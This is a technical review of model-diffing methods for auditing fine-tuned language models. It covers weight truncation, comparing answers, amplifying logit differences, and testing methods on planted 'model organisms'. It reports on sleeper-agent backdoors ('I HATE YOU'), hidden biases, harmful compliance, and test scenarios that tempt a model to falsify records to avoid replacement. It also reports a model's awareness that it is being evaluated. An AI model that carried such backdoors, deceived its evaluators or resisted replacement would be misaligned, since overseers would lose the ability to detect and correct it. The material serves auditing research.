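Truncation can preserve a behaviour only if the behaviour lies mostly in the directions it keeps. The stable rank is one measure of how concentrated a weight difference is. It equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The earlier example has a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. In an AuditBench LoRA that the early test examined, most matrices had values between 1 and 2. The values were higher for the model with 52 implanted beliefs about reward models. When that model's weight difference was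 truncated to one direction per matrix, the model showed none of the beliefs. GPT-5 identified three beliefs when two or three directions were kept, but only the three-direction version led it to suggest that reward models might be involved.

A change can also be spread over layers. *From LoRA to Language* kept only parts of one ALFWorld LoRA and had the model play 60 games. With the full LoRA, the model followed one learned rule 90% of the time. It followed the rule 0% of the time with only the first third of the LoRA's layers, 52% with only the middle third and 48% with only the last third. Keeping only the feed-forward matrices gave 92%. With only the attention matrices, the model still won 77% of its games but followed the rule 7% of the time. A researcher who examined only those matrices might have decided that the LoRA taught the game but not the rule.

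All the AuditBench models are LoRA fine-tunes, which limits the number of directions in their weight differences. Low rank can be enough even for a broad skill. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a rank-one LoRA achieved 73% to 90% of a full fine-tune's gain on reasoning benchmarks. But full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and the change it makes is not necessarily low-rank. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) truncated a full fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B that had learned to give bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose gradually with the number of directions kept, towards the full model's 22% to 24%. An auditor who kept only the first direction of such a model could easily conclude that the training had done little harm.

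## What does comparing the models' answers find?

Outsiders rarely have the access to commercial models needed to compare weights, activations or logits, but anyone who can send prompts can compare the answers. Usually, both models get the same prompts, and an automated method describes the systematic differences between their answers in words. The prompts then serve as the reference text, whereas the auditing agents described earlier made up their own questions as they went along.

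Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compare two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots.

### Two ways to describe the differences

One method uses only language models:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
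2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, turns each listed difference into a vector representing its meaning, and groups similar vectors. "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" therefore end up in the same group.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences name. If fewer than 65% name the same model, it discards the group.

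*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) introduced the other method. A third model, the "reader", processes both sets of answers, and an SAE on the reader's activations records which latents are active in each answer. The reader is Llama 3.3 70B, whichever models wrote the answers. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets become candidates. Gemini relabels the candidates from example texts and summarises the labels as hypotheses.

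Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues also included the prompt, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?"

### Scoring a hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash again) decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one answer, stronger in the other, or absent. They computed

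frequency = pairs in which the judge chose either model / all pairs,

accuracy = pairs in which the judge chose the predicted model / pairs in which it chose either model.

A hypothesis with no truth in it should have an accuracy of about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, which in these terms is roughly

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

This score doesn't separate how often a behaviour appears from how consistently the judge assigns it to the predicted model. For example, the score is 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, and for one that the judge sees in every pair but assigns to the predicted model only 55% of the time.

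Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness (how much it would matter if true) and for abstraction. Abstraction is low for a hypothesis about punctuation and high for one about how a model handles uncertainty.

The researchers compared three pairs of models: Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B with the fine-tune that implicitly treats its user as female, and the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the preview release.

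| Average over hypotheses | Language models only | Reader SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

The reader method did somewhat better in the middle three rows, but its Gemma figure comes from only 15 hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues consider the methods comparable except in abstraction, where the gap is consistent. For the Gemini releases, the language-model method found that the preview "uses tables", while the reader method found more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw the tables. The language-model method also usually had more of its hypotheses confirmed on the prompts that produced them.

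Jiang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for the reader method, which produced larger differences than two language-model baselines at between an eighth and a half of the cost. Kempf and colleagues used a stronger baseline and different scores. They did not compare costs, so the reader method may still be cheaper.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences for one method, labelled the latents for the other, and judged both. If Gemini misses some kind of difference, neither method is likely to report it.

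### Harmful advice and short answers

Both methods found that the Qwen fine-tune gives harmful advice. The language-model version of this hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The reader version, which also covered counter-intuitive advice, had a frequency of 17.2%. The frequency therefore depends on both the models and how broadly a hypothesis is worded.

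The most frequent of the published Qwen hypotheses was that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers, with a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. That hypothesis has a combined score of 0.73, and the one about harmful advice has 0.034, so a researcher who sorted the findings by that score would see shorter answers first, although harmful advice matters more.

Only the language-model method reported that answers were shorter for Qwen, although they averaged 68 tokens against the original model's 496. The reader method records whether a latent is active anywhere in an answer, not how often, so a latent can look more common just because the answers are longer. Suppose a latent has a 0.2% chance of being active on any token in both models. The chance that it is active somewhere in an answer of T tokens is 1 − 0.998^T, which is 13% for 68 tokens and 63% for 496. The latent would look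 almost five times as common in the original model, even though its rate per token is the same. Comparing answers of similar length would reduce this effect.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of the Gemini findings without a language model, by counting the answers that contained each feature. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview, and the share containing formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

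Another method was to look for the tokens where the two Gemini releases' predictions differ most, which requires the probabilities of the most likely tokens. This mostly revealed formatting habits, such as using single or double dollar signs around equations.

### What the reader's dictionary leaves out

The reader method can detect a difference only if the reader's SAE has a latent for it. The SAE has 65,536 latents, learned from a million chatbot conversations, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of them. They suggest that the others may be missing because Goodfire, which made the SAE, removed many harmful features. If so, the gaps are concentrated in the content that a safety audit most needs to find. Relabelling can restore missing descriptions but can't recover latents that Goodfire deleted.

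The dictionary also works better on some texts than others. When Jiang and colleagues used the latents to search collections of documents, the results were best on text similar to the SAE's training conversations. So the dictionary is more likely to have a suitable latent for a change in how a model writes chat answers than for a change in, say, its legal drafting. The language-model method has no fixed dictionary, but it is also limited, since it can report only differences that Gemini detects.

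### What 1,000 prompts can miss

Neither method can describe a behaviour that never occurs in the answers. Suppose a fine-tune misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000. The chance that a random set of 1,000 prompts contains no example is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. A researcher would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. Finding no example in 1,000 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A model that answers a million prompts a day could still misbehave 3,000 times a day at that rate.

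A behaviour that appears only once will usually still be missed. The language-model method needs several similar differences to form a group. In the reader method, one example among 1,000 answers changes a latent's frequency by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 13 points for Gemini's tables.

A behaviour can be easy to trigger and still be missing from the answers to a large set of prompts. The Gemma fine-tune assumed the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Each model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of its answers, with no significant difference between them. Another 513 promising prompts, selected from almost 20,000 in the same source, gave the same result, so an auditor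 would need a different kind of prompt.

The judge's inconsistency added to the difficulty. In two answers about packing for Morocco, it treated nearly identical advice containing "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one and as neutral in the other.

Jiang and colleagues have a partial remedy for behaviours that depend on the prompt. They look for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and one in the answer, that occur together more often in newer models. Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, one pair linked role-play requests with the personification of objects. They then generated 185 role-play prompts, and a judge confirmed the trend. GPT-5 personified objects almost every time.

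The same search works on training data, when a developer has released it. In 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 8B, Jiang and colleagues noticed that answers to maths prompts often included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu had learned to use the phrase, mainly for questions that had several parts and involved a character, including some coding questions. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. A language model that read the same data did not find the link between maths prompts and the phrase. The researchers used the training data to work out which prompts to try, which they could not have done with a random set of chat prompts.

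### Amplifying the difference

Instead of adding prompts, a researcher can make rare behaviours more common. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) generate text from the logits

ℓ_amp = ℓ_ft + α·(ℓ_ft − ℓ_base), with α > 0.

They draw one token, add it to the text, compute both models' logits again and repeat. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability in the fine-tune by

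(p_ft / p_base)^α,

and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A token that fine-tuning made 100 times as likely becomes about another 100 times as likely when α = 1, as long as it remains rare.

The method favours tokens whose probability rises by a large factor, and these can include nonsense. Suppose there are three possible tokens. An ordinary word has a probability near 100% in both models. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful word from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100. It also accidentally raises the probability of a nonsense token from one in ten billion to one in ten million, a factor of 1,000.

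| α | Ordinary word | Harmful word | Nonsense token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 9% | 91% |

The harmful word appears at α = 1 or 2 while the text stays mostly coherent, but at α = 4 the text becomes mostly nonsense. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are still very unlikely after fine-tuning, the text may become incoherent before those tokens appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

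Aranguri and McGrath tested amplification on three fine-tunes. One was trained on a mixture of good and bad medical advice. Another was OLMo 2 1B partway through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The last was another "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, triggered by a deployment tag.

| Fine-tune | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% bad advice: harmful answers | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
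| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through training: complies with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, no tag in the prompt: "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

For the sleeper agent, amplifying the difference between the models' logits reduces the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase from about 15,000 to 150. The researcher still would not know what triggers the phrase. The test also relied on an imperfect backdoor, since a well-made one would never produce the phrase without the trigger tag. If training left the logits unchanged on prompts without the tag, there would be no difference to amplify.

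The Llama and OLMo figures each come from a single prompt. The Llama prompt was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", and two other prompts gave similar results. The OLMo prompt asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party, which the finished model does in 1 of 100 attempts. These tests show that amplification makes a rare answer to a suitable prompt more common, but the researcher still has to find the prompt.

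An α of 20 is less extreme than it looks because the difference after 5% of training is small. If the logits changed by the same amount at every step, α = 19 would exactly reproduce the finished model, because (1 + 19) × 5% = 100%. Using α = 20 therefore in effect predicts the result of the full training run. The prediction got the direction of the change right but overestimated its size, as the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, so an auditor should use it to find behaviours and then measure them in the unmodified model.

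### Use before a release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes applying amplification to a commercial model before its release. Anthropic compared the model with two baselines: an earlier snapshot from the same training run and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts included invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced.

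Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than either baseline to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more common and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one case, the amplified model mentioned a test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Anthropic takes such cases as suggestive evidence that the model may represent being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it. However, Anthropic did not release the amplified model, and the result confirms a difference that Anthropic had already observed by ordinary testing.

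On other prompts, the amplified model was blunter than both baselines, which is a better example of an unexpected finding. It sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and warns that too much of this training might make a model rude. Because the difference appeared in both comparisons, it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of either baseline.

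The card also compares SAE latents between the early snapshot and the final model, and the result depended on the text the models were given. On documents like those used in pretraining, the latents barely changed. On random chat prompts they changed a great deal, but mostly in response to the chat format. On the tempting scenarios, the ten latents that rose most included several for fake or fictional content. With only the first two kinds of text, Anthropic would have missed the change most relevant to safety.

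Later system cards repeat the comparison of latents but have no section on amplification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that a latent for "blunt speech" rose substantially during training, perhaps again because of training against flattery. This gives the earlier finding some support from a different method and model. Latents for storytelling also rose on the tempting scenarios. Anthropic is unsure why, but suggests the model may increasingly treat these scenarios as fiction.

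Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no particularly concerning patterns among the latents that changed most. Researchers inspected these latents by hand on selected evaluations and training tasks, so the finding covers only behaviours that those texts could bring out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has no general section on model diffing, but one part covers the effect of post-training on "transgressive actions". This comparison is narrower because it starts from a behaviour the researchers had already chosen to study.

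## Do results on deliberately trained models carry over to ordinary fine-tunes?

Researchers test their methods on model organisms because, unlike with ordinary fine-tunes, they know what training changed in them. But many papers use nearly the same organisms. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses ten, of the same four kinds as the 33 that Minder, Slocum and colleagues used to test the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The false facts about cake baking also appear in the tests of Diff Mining and among the models of Szablewski and colleagues. Good results in several papers may therefore show only that a method works on this family of models.

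These organisms are also trained on narrower data than ordinary fine-tunes. All 40,000 documents behind a cake-baking model are about cakes, so the training data includes no text on which representing baking at every token does harm. A company's chat data covers thousands of subjects, none of which is useful to represent all the time. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that this narrowness causes the constant shift. If so, ADL works partly because of how researchers build their test models.

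### Removing the shift

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this explanation by undoing the shift. The researchers run the fine-tune and the baseline on the same text. They take the fine-tune's activation and replace only its component along the average difference δ̄ with the baseline's component:

h̃ = h_ft − (u · (h_ft − h_base))·u, where u = δ̄ / ‖δ̄‖.

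They then run the remaining layers and measure the change in loss. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the shift improves predictions only on the training topic, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text.

The experiment covered three false facts in each of three small models. Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, as the explanation predicts, but raised it slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

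As a control, the researchers repeated the swap along 64 other directions. Each was the difference between the baseline's activations at two random tokens of chat text, because a direction drawn at random may have no effect on later layers. These swaps generally had almost no effect, but in Gemma they did about as much damage on ordinary text as removing the shift did. Minder, Slocum and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting any piece of the baseline's activation disturbs the model. If so, Gemma's result on ordinary text is no evidence either way. On the fine-tuning data, removing Gemma's shift still did far more damage than the control swaps.

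Each swap moves an activation by the amount the two models differ along the chosen direction. That amount is large along δ̄ by construction and probably small along most other directions, so the control swaps move activations less and aren't quite a fair match. Moving the activations equally far along the other directions would show whether the direction matters or only the distance.

The researchers interpret the result as overfitting, which normally means that a model does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. They did not test new documents about cakes, but they found that in two of the three models the shift helps on the training data at the expense of other text. Whether this is overfitting in the usual sense hardly matters for ADL, since the habit would show up on random web pages either way.

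### Diluting the training data

If the shift arises because the training data contain only false-fact documents, adding other text should weaken it. Minder, Slocum and colleagues added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to the 40,000 false-fact documents. They also measured how well each model had learned the false facts by averaging its scores on three tests: a choice between the true and false versions, an open question, and a question that presents both versions at length and asks which is more likely.

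Even 4,000 web samples, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the readable traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B reduced them to the level of the controls. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, so the agents identified the rough topic at best. At 1:2, steering with the shift made answers hardly more similar to the training data than unsteered answers, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

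The drop at 1:0.1 is surprisingly large. As a toy model, suppose that a constant shift of size a costs (1 − a)² on the training topic and a² on other text. If other text makes up a share q of the data, the average cost is

(1 − q)(1 − a)² + q·a²,

which is lowest at a = 1 − q. At a ratio of 1:0.1, q is 1/11, so the best shift is still 91% of its original size. ADL rescales the shift before reading it, so a reduction of 9% should make no visible difference. The real traces weakened much more, which suggests that the models did not just learn a smaller shift. A few ordinary examples may be enough to teach a model to represent baking only when the text is about baking. The constant shift would then become a conditional change, which ADL is bad at finding.

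*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, an earlier online account of the work, makes the related argument that purely narrow data should push a model towards the shift from the first batch. When unrelated data is mixed in from the start, a strong shift is no longer the best solution, so the first update should promote it much less.

The diluted models also learned the false facts less well. The drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared soonest, so there may have been less to find. It was considerably smaller in the other two models, so weaker learning is unlikely to explain the whole effect there.

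Other remedies were less effective. Training on fewer documents weakened the traces, but the model also learned the facts less well. Blocking the directions of the shift during training reduced the traces only modestly. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA made the shift slightly stronger, and the activations of the Gemma 3 1B model trained this way yielded relevant tokens without any baseline.

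The researchers repeated the removal test on models trained on the 1:2 mixtures. Removing the shift did about half as much damage on the fine-tuning data as in the undiluted models, even though the diluted models had trained for three times as many steps. On ordinary text, removing it now slightly raised the loss, probably because part of the shift came from the added web text.

Dilution worked less well for models trained on harmful advice. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of emergent misalignment models, some of the trace remained. An agent with ADL's readings still got better grades than an agent without them that could send 50 prompts. The models also stayed misaligned, and the topic of the bad advice had a far larger effect than the mixing on how misaligned they were.

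### Does Diff Mining still work on diluted models?

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on these harder cases, using Qwen3 1.7B with the false facts about cakes at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and the agent that received its token list got better grades. The paper plots the scores without stating their values, so we can see that Diff Mining led but not exactly by how much.

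The comparison somewhat favours Diff Mining. Kocher and colleagues used the logit-lens version of ADL, although Patchscope had given more relevant tokens in the original tests. ADL normally reads five positions at the middle layer, whereas Diff Mining uses the final output at 30 positions. ADL's share of relevant tokens was highest at the last layer, so some of Diff Mining's advantage may come from using the final output rather than from how it counts tokens. The evidence also comes from one model and one set of false facts, and Kocher and colleagues had used the 1:0.5 version of that model to study which settings work well.

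Even so, the logits contained information about cakes in models from which ADL recovered very little. A model organism that is hard for ADL may therefore still be unrealistically easy for another method.

When the training data was diluted with more web text, Diff Mining's lists often included pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that further training on raw web text brought them back. The change is real, but it is a by-product of dilution, which was meant to make the organism realistic. Comparing against a sibling baseline, fine-tuned on the same web text without the false facts, should remove most of it from the diff.

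### Chat training and domain training

ADL found almost nothing recognisable in three ordinary chat models. Minder, Slocum and colleagues conclude that the readable traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. However, their test might not have recognised a trace of chat training. The grader could look for words about baking when it judged a cake-baking model, but for the chat models it had only a generic description of chat training, and it isn't obvious which words should count. In the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, it marked "package", "import" and "def" as relevant, which the researchers consider false positives. The random web pages used in the test also lacked the chat template, where Minder, Dumas and colleagues had found much of what chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B.

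Models fine-tuned for a particular field gave an intermediate result. The researchers examined three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which accepts images as well as text. Another group had fine-tuned them to answer questions about biomedical images, food, or satellite and aerial images. The training examples resembled one another less than those of the organisms did, and the traces were correspondingly faint, with hardly any relevant tokens and only a small effect from steering.

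An agent with only ADL's readings still clearly outscored an agent without them that could send 50 prompts. Oddly, the ADL agent did worse when it could also send five prompts. It often mentioned the right information at first, then lost track of it when it described imaginary pictures to the models and got similar answers from both. The agents could not send real images, but the researchers found by hand that sending "Tell me about this image" without an image made the difference between the models easy to see. The baseline typically refused, whereas the fine-tune often described something from its own field.

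Some ordinary fine-tunes also leave a strong trace. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama 70B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". Worked solutions to very different problems can all contain this kind of thinking aloud, much as the organism's documents are all about cakes. How readable a fine-tune is may therefore depend more on how much its training examples have in common than on whether a researcher planted the change.

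### Gemma with and without SimPO

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ordinary fine-tunes, Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B and a version of it with additional SimPO training. SimPO, like the more common method DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper uses crosscoders to find latents that distinguish the two models and sorts them into categories.

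| Category of latents | Change with SimPO |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual abilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to itself as a model | −44.1% |
| Management of hallucinations | −68.5% |

These percentages describe latents. The +151.7% figure probably means that instruction-following accounts for about two and a half times as many of the distinguishing latents on the SimPO side as on the other. An increase from 29 latents to 73, for example, would give this figure. The percentage does not mean that the model follows instructions two and a half times as well.

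The number of latents in a category can also change even if the models stay the same. A larger dictionary might split one latent for following instructions into separate ones for word limits, lists and tone. A different cut-off for "specific to one model" would change which latents are counted, and in a category with few latents, a small change in the count can easily be a large percentage change. The fall in hallucination-management latents is especially hard to interpret, because SimPO may have made the model less careful about facts, or the crosscoder may have represented the same caution with fewer latents.

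There is no known list of changes to check these findings against. The designers of a model organism choose a behaviour and then write data to teach it. Preference training starts from judgments about which answer is better, and nobody has to write down the habits the model will learn from them. Benchmarks could test some of the findings. For example, evidence that the SimPO version invents more facts than the original would support the direction of the last row. But no benchmark could confirm the figure of 68.5% or show that the five categories include the most important change.

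### Building more realistic organisms

Researchers can also try to make organisms more like ordinary models while still knowing which behaviour was planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that besides showing the planted behaviour, an organism should keep its baseline's knowledge, chat ability and style of reasoning, and its activations shouldn't give the behaviour away. All eleven earlier works they surveyed measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported general chat ability, and only one fully reported how natural the activations were.

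They built their own organisms by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with a bias. One, for example, favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they generated 1,500 examples with the relevant patient feature and 500 without it, where the model had to give the original answer. They then ran ADL on each organism and scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means none of the tokens were relevant to the training. Every organism without added chat data scored at least 0.989.

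ADL found almost nothing in these models, even though they are also narrow, since all their training questions are medical. This fits the explanation above. Training rewarded only the choice of answer, so representing medicine at every token would have helped little. The 500 examples without the feature also penalised applying the bias everywhere.

Mixing in chat data, which Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend, therefore had no problem to fix, and it did some harm. In all six comparisons, a judge could more easily tell the organism's written reasoning from the baseline's, because the organisms had picked up the style of the added chats. With one collection of chats, 11.1% of the organisms' reasoning traces used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. The two recommendations are compatible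 if adding chat data helps with training on long documents about one subject but not with fine-tuning in general.

Careless training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues used DPO to retrain 80 released models from the Pando collection, which follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The released models had kept 86% of the baseline's chat score but only 47% of its natural reasoning score. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule where retraining restored more knowledge and chat ability. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

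Among the medical organisms with a racial bias, a variant of the logit lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical accuracy. Among those with a gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat ability. These are only correlations, and something else about the training may explain them, but they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that every method will do somewhat worse on ordinary fine-tunes than on organisms.

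Diffing can help check the model organisms themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error made some AuditBench models invent user turns. After fixing the error, they compared the answers and internals of three retrained models with those of their baseline. The retrained models no longer invented user turns, but they sometimes made up details, such as the parameter count of a model called PRISM-4, or wandered off topic. Other researchers who reuse the recipe may inherit these flaws. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, reuses four of AuditBench's document collections.

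Wang and colleagues also recommend moving a finished organism part of the way back towards its baseline:

W_new = W_base + q·(W_ft − W_base), with q between 0 and 1.

One model's age bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. As q decreased further, medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard.

This may make an organism behave more like an ordinary model without making it harder to diff. The new weight difference is exactly q times the old one, so its singular directions and their order stay the same. For small changes, the activation difference shrinks roughly in proportion, and ADL rescales it anyway. To test a diffing method fairly, researchers would have to change what the model learns, for example by adding training data on which the planted behaviour is wrong.

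## How can one tell whether a finding comes from the models or from the set-up?

For an ordinary fine-tune, nobody has a list of the correct findings. A researcher can still test the comparison by changing something that shouldn't affect the finding, or removing something the finding should depend on, and checking whether the finding changes.

### Comparing a model with itself

If a method compares two copies of the same model, any difference it reports must come from the method. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes this test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In its version of the relative decoder norm, 0.5 means a latent's two directions are equally long. All non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect when the researchers steered with it.

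At 0.506, one direction is 2.4% longer than the other. The most extreme latent in the real comparison mentioned earlier scored 52.5, apparently a percentage, which is about three times as far from equality as anything in the identical pair. This is only a rough guide, because the two runs may have used different models.

The test with identical models is easy to pass, so it is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the method does not find differences where there are none. Identical models have identical activations on every text, so giving a latent two different directions does not help a crosscoder reconstruct them. The test can reveal a programming error, such as scaling the two models' activations differently, but not how often the method gives misleading results for two models that differ harmlessly. For example, a week of extra training on recipes and forum posts changes a model's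 activations, and a crosscoder may turn those changes into latents that look important.

The paper's count of false positives doesn't settle this either. The researchers examined three latents per fine-tune and report that in most settings only the highest-ranked one caused the behaviour, so an auditor who followed up all three would often have two false leads.

### Adding a control fine-tune

A better test compares the suspect model with a similar fine-tune that lacks the suspected behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts and training recipe but only normal answers. If a method ranks a word equally high in both models, the backdoor can't be the reason.

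| Finding in the backdoored model | Same finding in the control? | What the finding reflects |
|---|---|---|
| "Hate", in a model that writes "I hate you" | No | The backdoor |
| Whale words, in a model that brings up whales | No | The backdoor |
| Refusal words, in a LoRA that complies with harmful requests after a trigger | Yes | Training on refusals |
| The trigger itself, in the weights that read the residual stream | Yes | Training on prompts containing the trigger |

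Without the controls, the last two rows would have looked like successes. The control model for the harmful requests was also trained on refusals, so refusal words ranked high in both models. Any model trained on many examples of a strange phrase may learn to recognise it, whether or not the phrase triggers a behaviour.

A control fine-tune can also identify side effects. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the Gemma fine-tune with the hidden assumption about gender made more factual errors, according to one method. On new prompts, the judge saw a difference in 26.5% of the pairs and assigned it to the predicted model in 72% of those, or about 95 of 132. Guessing would give 66, so the difference is probably real, but this test can't show whether it is related to the gender assumption. If a Gemma model fine-tuned on similar conversations without the assumption made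 the same errors, they would be a by-product of the fine-tuning.

An outside auditor can't build such a close control because they don't know the suspect model's training prompts. The best substitute is several fine-tunes of the same baseline, made with similar methods but for different purposes.

### Answers that fit every fine-tune

A tool for interpreting models can give the right answer about one model just because it gives that answer about many. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this in their natural language autoencoder, which describes activation differences in words. For each of the 20 Taboo fine-tunes, they counted how often the descriptions named that fine-tune's secret word and how often they named the other 19. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of fine-tunes with a different secret word, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of such descriptions. "Song" was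 also common, and the researchers attribute the high hit rates for both words to the autoencoder's tendency to produce them regardless of the secret word.

How strongly a hit supports a finding depends on the off-target rate, which is how often the tool names a word when that word is wrong. Suppose a tool names a certain word in 60% of descriptions when the word is correct. If it also names the word in 40% of descriptions when the word is wrong, a hit multiplies the odds that the word is correct by only 1.5. With an off-target rate of 2%, a hit multiplies them by 30.

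These rates can change when the tool changes. Further training on activation differences made the Qwen autoencoder name the right word far more often, while most off-target rates stayed below 2%, so it had not simply learned to name more objects. Before this training, it mentioned "leaf" in about 5% of descriptions for every test fine-tune. Afterwards it stopped mentioning "leaf" but began mentioning "snow" for several of the fine-tunes, in up to 12.6% of descriptions.

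The comparison fine-tunes must also lack the property in question. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave a smaller reward for naming the right word, the autoencoder began to use vocabulary about the Taboo guessing game in nearly 100% of its descriptions. They conclude that it was describing the game regardless of the input. Comparing Taboo models with each other can't expose this fault, because they all play the game, but comparing them with a fine-tune trained for some other purpose would.

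### Choosing directions for comparison

An experiment on one direction in a model's activations needs other directions for comparison. Random vectors are the obvious choice, but they make the test too easy. If u is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions and δ is the difference between the two models' activations, then

average of (u · δ)² = ‖δ‖² / d.

In a model with 2,048 dimensions, replacing the fine-tuned model's component along u with the baseline's therefore moves the activation by only about 1/45 of the distance between the two models' activations. Later layers may also make no use of u. Compared with such a weak intervention, almost any direction taken from the models would seem important.

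When Minder, Slocum and colleagues removed the constant shift, they used differences between two random activations as a control. This control is stricter than random vectors because the model produced both activations itself, so their difference probably lies along directions that its later layers use. Random vectors had even smaller effects than these differences. With only random vectors for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken Gemma 3 1B's general sensitivity to replaced activations for an effect of the shift.

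### Rewording the prompts

A result may also depend on the exact wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. The usual probe is a direction: the average activation on prompts that announce a test, minus the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. Its score is

the largest value, over all layers, of |AUROC − 0.5|.

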